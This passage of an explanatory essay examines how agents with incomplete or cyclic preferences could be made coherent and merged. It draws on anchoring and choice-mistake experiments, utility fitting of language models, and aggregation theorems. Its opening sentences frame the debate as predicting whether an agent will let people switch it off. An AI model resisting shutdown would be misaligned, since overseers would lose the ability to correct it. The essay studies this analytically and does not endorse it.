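Wentworth replied that this only moves the completion to the start, because once B has picked a plan, it will behave as if it has complete preferences that fit the plan. He argued that to predict whether an agent will let people switch it off, we need to know how it behaves after picking a plan, not which plans it would once have accepted.

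Petersen's article had already likened such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but its choice was still arbitrary. Petersen added, in reply to Wentworth, that an agent with gaps might choose differently if offered the same options again, so its first choice does not reveal a preference. We also can't say that the mule values the hay and the water exactly equally, because it would then always choose a slightly larger bale over the water, and it may not.

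Petersen accepts that gaps in an agent's preferences can partly close when it meets options it never anticipated. Suppose B swaps 10 wilderness for 10 knowledge and then discovers that it can swap the knowledge for 9 wilderness. It has to refuse the second swap, or it will end up with less wilderness than it had at the start. It then reliably chooses 10 knowledge over 9 wilderness, although it never ranked them.

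He also proves a limit on how far this can go. If a party has ranked five wilderness projects and five research projects but never compared the two kinds, the choice between the best wilderness project and the best research project stays unsettled however many unexpected choices the party meets. The other 24 pairings of a wilderness project with a research project are not guaranteed to stay unsettled.

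In a merger, it matters a lot when a party hands over its values. If B hands them over before it chooses a plan, its whole range is still open. If someone reconstructs them from B's behaviour after it has committed to both offers, they will find a much narrower range and may mistake it for what B valued all along. Even then, B's plan covers only the choices it foresaw, so unlike a utility function, it does not tell B what to do if it unexpectedly has to choose between Research and Preserve.

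### How strong is the pressure?

Bales doubts that advanced AIs will become fully immune to exploitation. Company boards face ruthless competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can give them cyclic preferences. For example, a majority made up of Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting this way because the cycles rarely hurt them or because voting has other benefits.

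A money pump also harms an agent only if someone operates it. The exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and control the things the agent wants. Someone who meets all these conditions can often use lies or threats instead, which work just as well on a coherent agent. Full coherence also takes effort that could go into other abilities, and if the agent's picture of the world is detailed enough, it requires more computation than any agent could perform.

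Bales identifies a further problem for an AI that trains its own successor. If the AI's preferences are cyclic, a successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of them. Suppose the professor handed her career to an agent who ranks the full professorship first, the associate post second and the assistant post third. The agent would spend her money to exchange the assistant post for the full professorship, which she likes less. A merged successor built from a repaired ranking could likewise spend one parent's resources on an outcome that parent likes less.

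Bales settles on the weaker prediction that the risk of exploitation will push AIs towards coherence, especially in situations they are likely to meet. He disagrees with Thornley about preference gaps. He suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness works when the aim is to model how an advanced AI behaves, though he does not develop the point.

The pressure could be strong in merger negotiations. The rival has resources the party wants and may have inspected the party's preferences or even its code. The party may also want to look like an attractive partner. If it completes its preferences for these reasons, the prospect of merging has caused the change, so we can't say the party would have changed anyway.

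An AI may be under pressure to become coherent without being able to respond to it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), whose lead author is Katja Grace, lists what would have to be true for an incoherent agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the problem and change its own preferences. The likely losses must be large enough for it to act, and it must see them as a reason to become coherent. According to the paper, the pressure always exists but may be so weak that it often makes no difference.

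*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) doubts that AIs can alter their preferences in the required way. Some systems can adjust their own reward models, but only within a framework that people designed for people's purposes. The paper concludes that an AI has no known way to turn a gap in its preferences into a preference by changing its objectives, as a person might. This objection applies to an AI genuinely completing its values, but not to the kind of commitment Wentworth and Lorell describe, which only requires following a policy.

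Developers may also have filled some gaps in the AI's preferences before the AI could do anything about them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data for training usually have to pick one of two answers and cannot say that the two are incomparable. An AI trained on this data may have complete preferences where those people had gaps.

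### Coherent in which direction?

Even strong pressure towards coherence would not determine what the agent ends up valuing. Grace imagines someone who finds an apple exactly as good as $1 and also exactly as good as $2. This person could trade $2 for an apple, and the apple for $1, without going against a preference, so $1 must be as good as $2. If the judgements extend to other goods, almost everything becomes as good as everything else. The person can then argue equally well for becoming more or less coherent.

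The professor has a similar problem. She may regret losing $60, but she wanted each of the three exchanges she paid for. Her preferences give her no reason to count the loss and ignore the three improvements. Grace accepts that people don't seem to reason like this, and that they tend to become more coherent over time. She asks why they do, and whether the explanation would apply to an AI.

Her guess about where reform leads is more reassuring. An agent that will exchange one red ball for anything between 10 and 15 blue balls will probably end up valuing a red ball at about 12 blue ones. It is unlikely to end up wanting something unrelated, such as to ride a dolphin. But in a merger, the difference between 10 and 15 may be what the parties are bargaining over. For Party B, every t from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a function close to where it started, but some of these functions put Preserve first and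 others put Research first.

### What to compare the merger with

We could measure the effect of coherentizing against the values the party has now or against the values it would have reached alone. Where its values have gaps, its present values are the better baseline. It can avoid sure losses without filling the gaps, and if it does commit to a policy, the exchange rate it seems to adopt depends on the offers it expects. A rival could therefore make almost any completion look inevitable by choosing which offers to predict. If the rival wanted B's function to favour knowledge, it could say B was bound to meet the offers that lead to a t between 0.25 and 0.4.

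A forecast of what the party would have done alone still helps us work out what the merger changed. Suppose B really would have met the original two offers and committed to both, for a net gain of 3 units of wilderness. If a merger sets B's t to 0.5 and gives B's function full control over these two choices, the merged agent would accept only the offer of 6 units of wilderness for 2 of knowledge. B would have narrowed its range either way, but the merger leaves it with 3 more units of wilderness and 2 fewer units of knowledge than it would have had alone, which is a loss at t = 0.2.

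When a party's values contradict each other, no outcome satisfies all of them, so they can't be a complete standard for judging the merger. The best comparison is with the repair the party would make after being shown the cycle and the possible ways to break it. If the professor would drop her preference for the assistant post over the full professorship, a merger that drops it has changed little. If she can't say which preference she would drop, the merger's designer is responsible for choosing one for her.

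## What happens when people or AI systems are pressed to be consistent?

Experimenters have shown people their own contradictions and recorded which judgements they gave up. They have also asked people to put exact prices on things they had never priced, and fitted utility functions to language models' answers. None of these studies involved a merger. Nobody handed over all their resources, no rival chose the questions, and the sums at stake were small. The studies still bear on coherentizing because they show what people and models do when asked for the kind of answers needed to construct a utility function.

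### Prices from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their US social security number. They then named the most they would pay for each. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had reason to take both seriously.

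The fifth of the class with the highest numbers would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest numbers would pay an average of $16. Their prices for wine also differed by a factor of about three. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better of two wines above the ordinary one. In every fifth of the class, the average price for the better wine was 35% to 59% higher than for the ordinary one.

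One student's prices look consistent on their own. Ariely and colleagues explain why with the example of a shopper whose number ends in 25. She might pay anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the better one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so her values don't determine whether she buys. If she happens to say yes to the ordinary bottle, she remembers that answer and makes her later ones fit it, so she has to say yes to the better bottle too and name prices of at least $25.

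So coherence does not prove that she had a price in mind before anyone asked. A utility function would fit her answers perfectly, but a different one would fit the answers she would have given if her social security number had ended in 10. Both functions complete the same preferences, and her number helped determine which one fit her answers.

The experimenters next used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which people could hear before they valued it. They wanted to rule out the possibility that the students had only been unsure what the products were worth in the shops. They asked some of their 132 subjects whether they would listen again for 10¢, and others whether they would do so for 50¢. The subjects then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 10¢ group asked for an average of 40¢ and the 50¢ group for 60¢, and both groups asked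 for more when the noise was longer.

This experiment also pressed people to be consistent. After each answer, a computer asked whether they would accept 5¢ less and whether they would accept 5¢ more. If their replies contradicted their price, it asked them to reconsider. After nine rounds, the two groups were no closer together. This kind of check can reveal that a price contradicts a person's other answers, but not that the price was arbitrary to begin with.

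The order of the questions also mattered. In a version with longer noises, people who started with 100 seconds and worked up asked for $5.56 to hear 300 seconds, while those who started with 600 seconds and worked down asked for $3.65.

The effect also occurs without money. In the last experiment, 59 people compared the noise with a drink made of vinegar and Gatorade. The experimenters first asked half of them about one minute of noise and the other half about three minutes. On average, the one-minute group would then put up with 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and the three-minute group with 162 seconds. Changing the opening question roughly doubled the exchange rate between the two bad experiences. If a question did the same to Party B's rate, moving it from one unit of knowledge per unit of wilderness to two, Research would fall from joint first to third.

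Bargaining may not remove the effect of an arbitrary starting point either. When students bid against one another in small groups to be paid for hearing the noise, the bids within each group moved closer together. But the average payment was 8¢ in groups first asked about 10¢ and 59¢ in groups first asked about $1.

Students with high social security numbers asked for more money to hear the noise, but they did not rank it any higher on a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and having a blood test. A single utility function has to fit both the prices and the ranking. If students ask for $2 more to hear the noise, and missing the bus is worse than the noise, then they may have to ask for more to miss the bus too. Coherentizing can therefore spread the effect of an arbitrary number to comparisons it had not affected.

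Later studies found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that such anchors had very little influence on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller effect. So the threefold differences in the students' prices are probably not typical. The point about coherence still holds, because it requires only that an arbitrary first answer can shape the consistent answers that follow. But we should not assume that every completion is this easy to influence.

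### Telling a gap from a tie

An experimenter can look for gaps by improving one option, as the extra £100 did for the nurse. Another of the noise experiments comes close to this test. Ariely and colleagues asked 44 students whether they would listen to a noise again, offering some of them 10¢ and the others 90¢. Among those offered 10¢, 55% accepted, compared with 73% of those offered 90¢, a difference small enough to be chance. If most of the students had already had an exact price between 10¢ and 90¢, far more of them should have accepted the larger offer. By the third noise, after they had named prices for two others, 41% accepted 10¢ and 82% accepted 90¢. This is what we would expect if the students began with a wide gap and closed it once they had to name a number. The evidence is only suggestive, because each group had about 22 students and no student faced both offers for the same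 noise.

Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti tested for gaps in people's preferences by letting them report that they could not rank two gambles, and paid them according to preferences estimated from their reports. About 40% of people reported at least one gap, though infrequently. When people had to choose instead, their answers contained more inconsistencies and reversals. Forcing an agent to fill its gaps can therefore produce contradictions that someone then has to repair.

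People can be unsure about more than what price to put on something. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after they had sampled it. Completing such a person's preferences means deciding whether she wants more or less of the experience, as well as how much it matters to her.

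### Showing people their contradictions

Savage was glad to correct his contradictory answers about gambles, but other people may not be. Mongin (2019) describes how the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in 1974. They gave 29 people a pair of choices like the $2,400 gambles. Those whose answers violated independence read an argument for obeying it, in Savage's style, and those whose answers obeyed it read an argument for violating it, in the style of Maurice Allais, the economist who devised the puzzle. Everyone then chose again.

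Mongin reports that 17 of the 29 violated independence in their final choices. Accounts differ on whether that was the count before or after the arguments, but most people in both groups kept their original answers. Researchers later repeated the test with 147 people and paid them according to their choices. Sixty violated independence before reading an argument and 61 did so afterwards, although 32 people had switched to obeying it and 33 had switched to violating it.

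Slovic and Tversky also ran the test in a different order, asking a new group to rate the two arguments before making any choices. The ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, but the choices clearly followed Savage's. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile this with their earlier result. The finding complicates the endorsement test, because a party might approve of a principle but reject its consequences, or do the reverse, depending on which it is asked about first.

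In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) measured people's views about principles separately from their choices. They offered 110 people, mostly students, six principles of consistent choice, including transitivity and independence. Anyone who adopted a principle agreed to let it pick a real-money gamble for them. Between 82% and 90% of people adopted each principle. To check that people weren't just agreeing to everything, the experimenters also offered a reversed version of each principle. Reversed transitivity, for example, gives you C over A if you prefer A to B and B to C. On average, only 11% of people adopted a reversed principle.

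Everyone then made 33 choices designed to produce violations. People who had adopted a principle broke it about as often as people who had not. Whenever someone's choices conflicted with a principle they had adopted, the experimenters showed them the choices and the principle and explained the conflict. People could change their choices, drop the principle, do both or leave everything as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter online version with 500 people that focused on independence.

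| Principle | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the principle | Did neither | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six principles | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Overall, people were more than three times as likely to change their choices as to drop the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by people's own standards. The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret, because some people may have wanted to keep both judgements but others were probably tired. In a version that charged people $1 for declining a principle, they left 33% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their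 last.

The six principles also differed in an important way that their average doesn't show. In the online experiment, people who had adopted independence changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time. Those who had adopted reversed independence, which almost nobody would defend, did so just as often. Some people may have been willing to follow whatever rule was on the screen. Among people who scored above average on a test of reflective reasoning, 27% changed their choices to fit independence and 30% dropped it. Lower scorers were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the principle.

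*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) supports this more cautious reading. The researchers reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people, testing the principle that if you would choose an option from three, you should still choose it when one of the others is no longer available. They confirmed that people want to follow all six principles. But they found evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of them, transitivity and the principle tested in the new experiment, and not for independence or the other three. They suggest that people may fail to recognise a violation of a complicated principle even when someone points it out.

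The method of persuasion may matter too. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes experiments that first explain a principle in the abstract, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, from experiments that confront people directly. A party in a merger could therefore resolve its inconsistencies differently depending on how its adviser presented them.

These experiments support repairing circular preferences more than repairing attitudes to gambles. Most people who saw that their preferences were circular were willing to change one, but we can't tell from the 66% in the table which preference they gave up.

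The experiments do not support filling gaps in people's preferences. Completeness was not one of the six principles, and someone who agrees that her preferences should not go in a circle has not agreed that she should rank everything. People also had to pick a gamble in every question, and Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their design cannot even identify indifference.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

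Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 large language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. One was "You receive a pet parrot", and another described AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and counted how often the model picked each one.

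A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they treated the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with its own mean, μ, and its own spread, σ. The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the difference between the means into a probability. If the means are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If they differ by one unit of the combined spread, it picks the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time. The researchers chose the means and spreads that best matched the model's answers, then tested how well these numbers predicted its preferences. A good fit means one scale can account for most of the answers.

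Larger models fitted better, were more decisive, and gave steadier answers when the researchers varied the wording or order of a question. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers to three questions are circular.

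A model's consistent answers are in one respect better evidence of existing preferences than the consistent prices a shopper gives. The shopper could remember her first answer and build on it. The researchers sampled each of the model's answers independently, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Forced choices in the training data could still have shaped the model's preferences by accident.

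The evidence on gaps is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming complete, though they recognise that decisive answers might be arbitrary. But a model allowed to reply only "A" or "B" cannot report a gap. If it picks each outcome half the time, it may find them equal, be unable to rank them, or have a habit of answering "A". Asking in both orders cancels that habit, but the result still looks like a tie.

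The fitted numbers can preserve a trace of a gap if we keep the spreads. Suppose a model answers on behalf of the nurse. It almost always picks the improved ward job over the original one, but picks the hospital ship about half the time against either. The following numbers reproduce this pattern:

| Option | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Original ward job | 0 | 0.1 |
| Hospital ship | 0.25 | 10 |
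| Improved ward job | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With these numbers, the model picks the improved job over the original more than 99.9% of the time, but over the ship only 51% of the time. The ship's very large spread shows that its position is unsettled. If someone submits only the means to a merger, that information is lost and the ship is placed exactly halfway between the two ward jobs.

The trend across models also cannot show whether greater consistency changes what a model prefers, because large and small models may differ in their data and training as well as their size. A better test would be to take one model, record which pairs it ranks firmly and which it ranks unsteadily, and then train it only to be consistent. We could then check whether its firm rankings survived and whether its unsteady ones all moved towards the same values.

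In a different kind of training experiment, Mazeika and colleagues deliberately changed a model's utilities to match the values of a citizen assembly. This reduced the model's political biases, including in situations outside the training data. The result shows that training can move a model towards a utility function that someone else has chosen. It doesn't show that consistency alone would replace a model's values, because the researchers intended to replace some of them. If a rival offered to make a party's preferences coherent by retraining it, the party would need to know the target utility function, because a test of coherence afterwards would not reveal whose values the function contained.

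## Does completing first produce a different merged agent?

A formula, a questionnaire or a round of retraining could each give Party B a utility function. In a complete-first merger, B therefore has a single value of t, its weight on wilderness, before the merger. The merged agent adds B's completed function to that of Party A, which has had a single function from the start. Once the parties have agreed on scales and weights, only t is left to choose, and we can work out how much it affects the merged agent.

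### What the merged agent chooses

Suppose A and B keep their earlier scales and weight their functions equally. The merged agent scores Preserve at 5 + 10t, Research at 1 + 10(1 − t), Split at 3 + 4 and War at 0.

| Value of t | Preserve | Research | Split | War | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0 | Research |
| 0.3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 | Preserve or Research |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 0 | Preserve |
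| 0.8 | 13 | 3 | 7 | 0 | Preserve |

The merged agent picks Preserve when t is above 0.3 and Research when it is below. Every value of t strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 keeps all of B's rankings, but five-sixths of that range leads to Preserve and one-sixth to Research.

Split never wins, whatever the weights. A finds a coin flip between Preserve and Research exactly as good as Split, and B prefers the coin flip. Any weighted sum that gives B some weight therefore scores the coin flip above Split, so at least one of Preserve and Research must also score above Split.

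How much t matters depends on the weights and scales of the two functions. If A's function counts half as much as B's, the dividing line rises from 0.3 to 0.4. If A's counts one and a half times as much, the line falls to 0.2, the bottom of B's range, and the merged agent picks Preserve for every t above it. Suppose instead that the parties rescale each function so that its best outcome scores 1 and War scores 0, and then add the two with equal weights. Even at t = 0.2, Preserve scores 1.25 and Research 1.2, so the merged agent picks Preserve whichever completion B brings.

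### When the choice of completion stops mattering

Voting theorists have a test for this situation. Konczak and Lang (2005), in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, call a candidate a possible winner if it wins under at least one way of completing the voters' preferences, and a necessary winner if it wins under all of them. In an ordinary count, a candidate who leads by 100 votes with 60 ballots left is a necessary winner, whatever those ballots contain. When the possible winners and the necessary winners are the same, asking the voters for more of their preferences cannot change the result.

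With equal weights on the original scales, Preserve and Research are both possible outcomes of the merger and neither is necessary. Asking B whether 7 units of wilderness are worth more to it than 3 units of knowledge would settle the outcome. If they are, t is above 0.3 and Preserve becomes necessary. B can answer without stating an exact exchange rate, and most of the gap in its preferences would remain.

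The test also shows that some earlier disputes about B's completion would not affect this choice. The three averages of B's utility set gave t values of about 0.37, 0.50 and 0.63 and ranked B's outcomes in three different ways, but the merged agent chooses Preserve with all three. It also chooses Preserve for every value from 0.35 to 0.7, the range of endpoints that left B's reflective self unable to rank Preserve, Research and Split.

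But this applies only while Preserve is available. If a flood destroys the wilderness site and the merged agent has to choose between Research and Split, it will choose Research if t is below 0.4 and Split if t is above 0.4. At t = 0.37, Research scores 7.3 and Split scores 7. At t = 0.63, Research scores only 4.7 and Split still scores 7. A successor that controls all of both parties' resources will face many menus, so a completion that makes no difference to its first choice may decide a later one.

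Konczak and Lang think their approach suits voters whose full preferences are unknown better than voters who refuse to compare. A party that shares Raz's view of friendship thinks no completion is right, so it may take little comfort in all of them agreeing on a decision. But their agreement does mean that nobody needs to choose a completion before the merged agent makes that decision.

One suggested way to narrow down several possible outcomes is to count the completions that favour each. *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* (Lang, 2020) surveys this and other methods. For A and B, the count depends on how we label B's utility functions. Preserve wins in 83% of the range if we measure by t, about 95% if by knowledge per unit of wilderness, and about 56% if by wilderness per unit of knowledge.

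Another method in Lang's survey picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available score is smallest. Lang notes that this method can select an option that wins under no completion, and Party B is an example. Judged by B's functions alone, Split is never more than 4 points below the best outcome, while Preserve and Research can each fall 6 points short, so the method selects Split. If we add A's function before applying the method, Preserve is never more than 2 points short and Split can be 6 points short, so Preserve wins. With a rule like this, it matters whether we apply it before or after combining the parties.

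### Merging with the gaps intact

A merge-first procedure adds A's function to every function in B's utility set and keeps all the results. As before, the two ends of B's range are enough to represent the whole set.

| Outcome | Party A | Party B at t = 0.2 and t = 0.8 | Merged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | 5 | 2 and 8 | 7 and 13 |
| Research | 1 | 8 and 2 | 9 and 3 |
| Split | 3 | 4 and 4 | 7 and 7 |
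| War | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The merged agent finds one option at least as good as another if both of its scores are at least as high. It therefore prefers Preserve to Split, and everything else to War, but it cannot rank Research against Preserve or Split. B had three gaps among these outcomes, and adding A's preferences closed one of them without anyone choosing a value of t. McCarthy and colleagues prove that merging by addition works very generally for parties whose options have lists of scores instead of single numbers.

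Economists usually justify adding utility functions by the Pareto principle, or unanimity principle, under which the merged agent should find x at least as good as y if every party does. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, for parties with complete preferences, this principle leads to a weighted sum of their utility functions. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends the result to parties whose preferences have gaps. Under a technical condition that A and B meet, the unanimity principle holds exactly when every function in the merged agent's set is a weighted sum of one function from each party's set, with no negative weights.

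The theorem limits which functions the merged agent can use, but not how many it must keep. The agent may use all of B's range, a narrow band of it or a single value. Danan and colleagues note that the merged ranking can be complete even if every party's ranking has gaps. It can also have more gaps than any party's ranking. If A and B never agree on weights, for example, the merged agent might rank only the pairs on which they are unanimous. It would then place the other three outcomes above War but leave those three unranked against each other, although A had ranked all four.

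An earlier paper by the same economists, *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities* (2013), compares a wide class of ways to combine sets of utility functions. Weighted sums leave the merged agent's utilities less indeterminate than the other methods do, but they do not always produce a single utility function.

The order of the two steps therefore sometimes makes no difference. If the parties fix their weights, merge with B's gaps intact and later settle on t = 0.5, they get the same agent as if they had completed B at 0.5 and then merged. Merging first lets them put off completing B and ask B only the questions that turn out to affect a decision.

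The order of completing and merging matters for the cautious rule that scores each option by its worst case. If someone submits B's worst-case scores (2 each for Preserve and Research, 4 for Split) as its utility function, the merged agent scores a coin flip between Preserve and Research at 5 and Split at 7, so it chooses Split. If the parties merge first and then look for the worst case, the coin flip scores 8 under every function in the merged set and beats Split. Completing first therefore makes the merged agent reject a gamble that B prefers to Split and A considers just as good as Split.

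### A ranking that neither party held

The unanimity principle does not apply to most of B's gaps. For example, A prefers Preserve to Research and B does not rank them, so they do not unanimously prefer either one. They still agree in one respect, since neither finds Research at least as good as Preserve.

Kurata and Nakamura think a merged ranking should respect agreement of this kind. Their principle, Pareto*, is that if no party finds x at least as good as y, the merged agent should not either. We can call it the support principle, because the merged agent may find x at least as good as y only if at least one party does.

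Completing the agents' values before merging them can give the merged agent a preference that neither original agent had. At t = 0.2, the merged agent scores Research 9 and Preserve 7, so it prefers Research, even though neither A nor B considered Research at least as good as Preserve. Only the completed version of B preferred Research.

Moving t to the midpoint doesn't avoid this. At t = 0.5 the merged agent ranks the four sure outcomes exactly as A does, so those rankings all have support, but not all of its rankings of gambles do. The table gives a pair of options for the midpoint and for each end of B's range. In every row, A prefers the first option and B has no ranking, but the merged agent prefers the second.

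| Value of t | First option | Second option | A's scores | Merged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Preserve | Research | 5 and 1 | 7 and 9 |
| 0.5 | Coin flip between Preserve and War | Coin flip between Research and Split | 2.5 and 2 | 5 and 6.5 |
| 0.8 | Split | 50% Preserve, 25% Research, 25% War | 3 and 2.75 | 7 and 7.25 |

The result in the last row is possible because A likes Split more than its views on Preserve and Research would suggest, and a completion that strongly favours wilderness can outweigh that. The result may be surprising, since 0.8 is the end of B's range where B most resembles A.

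Reducing B's influence does not solve the problem either. Suppose B's function, completed at 0.5, counts a hundredth as much as A's, and the first coin flip in the middle row becomes a gamble with a 40.1% chance of Preserve and a 59.9% chance of War. A still prefers this gamble to the second coin flip, by 2.005 to 2, and B still has no ranking. The merged agent scores the two options 2.025 and 2.045, so it prefers the second coin flip. However little weight B has, we can find two gambles so close in value to A that B's completed function decides which one the merged agent prefers.

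### The only single utility function that passes

Kurata and Nakamura prove that the support principle holds if and only if the merged agent represents every combination of the parties' utility functions. For each way of picking one function from each party's set, some function in the merged set must be a weighted sum of the functions picked. The weights cannot be negative or all zero, but they may differ from one combination to the next. Under Danan and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the merged agent can discard most combinations.

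The merge-first procedure meets this requirement, because it keeps A's function plus B's function for every t. A merged agent with only one utility function has a much harder task, because that one function has to represent every combination at once. Call it M, and set its zero point at War. Since M must represent the combination with t = 0.2, it equals a times A's function plus b times B's function at 0.2, for some weights a and b. It must also represent the combination with t = 0.8, perhaps with different weights c and d. The two descriptions have to agree on every outcome:

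- Preserve: 5a + 2b = 5c + 8d
- Research: a + 8b = c + 2d
- Split: 3a + 4b = 3c + 4d

Adding the first two lines gives 6a + 10b = 6c + 10d. Doubling the third gives 6a + 8b = 6c + 8d. Subtracting this from the sum leaves 2b = 2d, so b = d and therefore a = c. The first line then reduces to 2b = 8b, so b = 0.

B therefore has no weight, and M is A's own utility function, apart from the choice of unit. A's function satisfies both the unanimity principle and the support principle, because if A and B both find x at least as good as y, then A does, and if neither does, then A doesn't. So the only single utility function that satisfies both is the one A had before the merger. The support principle alone implies this result.

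This conclusion is an inference from applying Kurata and Nakamura's theorem to A and B, and they do not state it themselves. The theorem requires a pair of outcomes that every function of every party ranks the same way, such as Preserve and War. It also requires the parties to agree on the probabilities in each gamble. The conclusion also assumes that the support principle covers all gambles among the four outcomes, including ones the merged agent may never face. If the principle covered only the sure outcomes, an equal-weight merger with any t above 0.4 would pass, because the merged agent would rank those outcomes as A does.

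The last step also depends on A's score of 3 for Split, which no fixed exchange rate between wilderness and knowledge can produce together with A's scores for Preserve and Research. If A scored Split at 2.4 instead, A's function would be of B's kind, with t = 5/6, just outside B's range. A single merged function could then have any t from 0.8 to 5/6, since each lies between A's value and every value B might hold. B would have a little influence, but only through the end of its range nearest to A.

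In the original example, a merged agent with A's utility function overrides a firm preference of B's, as well as filling the gaps in B's preferences. Consider a gamble with a 49% chance of Preserve, a 49% chance of Research and a 2% chance of War. B prefers it to Split by 4.9 to 4 under every function in its set, while A narrowly prefers Split, by 3 to 2.94. An equal-weight merger would choose the gamble, by 7.84 to 7, for every value of t, but a merged agent with A's utility function chooses Split.

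Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting also leads to one party deciding everything. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) summarises it as showing that, with at least three options, only a dictatorship can always combine complete rankings into a complete, consistent ranking while respecting unanimous preferences and settling each pair solely by how people rank that pair. The theorem does not identify the dictator, whereas the support principle picks out A rather than B because A has no gaps.

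### Is the support principle fair to both parties?

The principle is hard to reject when the parties have the same values. If two copies of Party B merge, the unanimity principle alone would allow their successor to adopt t = 0.2, although both copies left the whole range open. Kurata and Nakamura show that under both principles, parties with the same utility set must produce a successor with that set. Two copies of B therefore merge into another B, as they surely should. Their successor cannot have just a single utility function. Neither copy judges Preserve to be at least as good as Research, or the reverse, so their successor must not make either judgement, and a single function always implies at least one of them.

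The principle is also familiar for parties with complete preferences. If neither party finds x at least as good as y, then both prefer y, and few people would object to a merged agent that prefers y too.

A principle familiar from complete preferences may still fail for incomplete ones, though. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, start from another plausible rule, that one gamble is better than a second only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. B's preferences break this rule, because B prefers the coin flip between Preserve and Research to Split without ranking either Preserve or Research above Split. Tarsney and colleagues combine the rule with a weak unanimity principle to argue against many kinds of preference gap. Lederman, writing alone, shows that the rule holds for complete preferences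 but conflicts with independence when preferences have enough gaps. Anyone who accepts B's preferences as reasonable has already given up one rule that seemed obvious for parties with complete preferences, and might give up the support principle too.

The main complaint is that it treats a preference and a gap differently. When A prefers Preserve to Research and B has no ranking, A's preference prevents the merged agent from preferring Research, but B's gap does not prevent it from preferring Preserve. A's preference has this effect however weak it is, even if most of B's functions strongly favour Research.

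The principles proposed by McCarthy and colleagues give gaps more protection. They imply that if one party cannot compare x and y, and every other party finds them exactly equal, the merged agent cannot compare them either. A gap therefore overrides ties, but it does not cancel another party's preference. The merge-first procedure satisfies these principles, yet under it A's preference for Preserve over Split still closes one of B's gaps.

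No single utility function satisfies this protection, not even A's own. A finds Split exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of Preserve and a 40% chance of War, and B cannot rank the two. Under the protection, the merged agent cannot find either one at least as good as the other, so its preferences must have a gap.

The support principle alone allows the merged agent either to follow A on Preserve and Research or to leave the pair unranked. B's values count for nothing only if we also require a single utility function. Someone who wants B's values to count can give up either the principle or the single function, and a complete-first merger gives up the principle.

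*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives a stronger reason not to apply the principle everywhere. It examines parties who are unsure of probabilities as well as unable to rank some options. In its example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform whose effects depend on which of two situations arises. Both think the probability of the first situation could be anything from 20% to 80%. Under the reform, Ann gains 30 units of utility in the first situation and loses 70 in the second, while Bob loses 70 in the first and gains 30 in the second. The status quo gives them both zero.

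The reform is worth 10 to Ann at a probability of 80% and 10 to Bob at 20%, so neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform. Under the support principle, their joint ranking therefore cannot put the status quo at least as high either. Yet in each situation one of them gains 30 and the other loses 70, so the reform lowers their average utility by 20 whatever happens. They agree only because each relies on a probability that would make the reform bad for the other.

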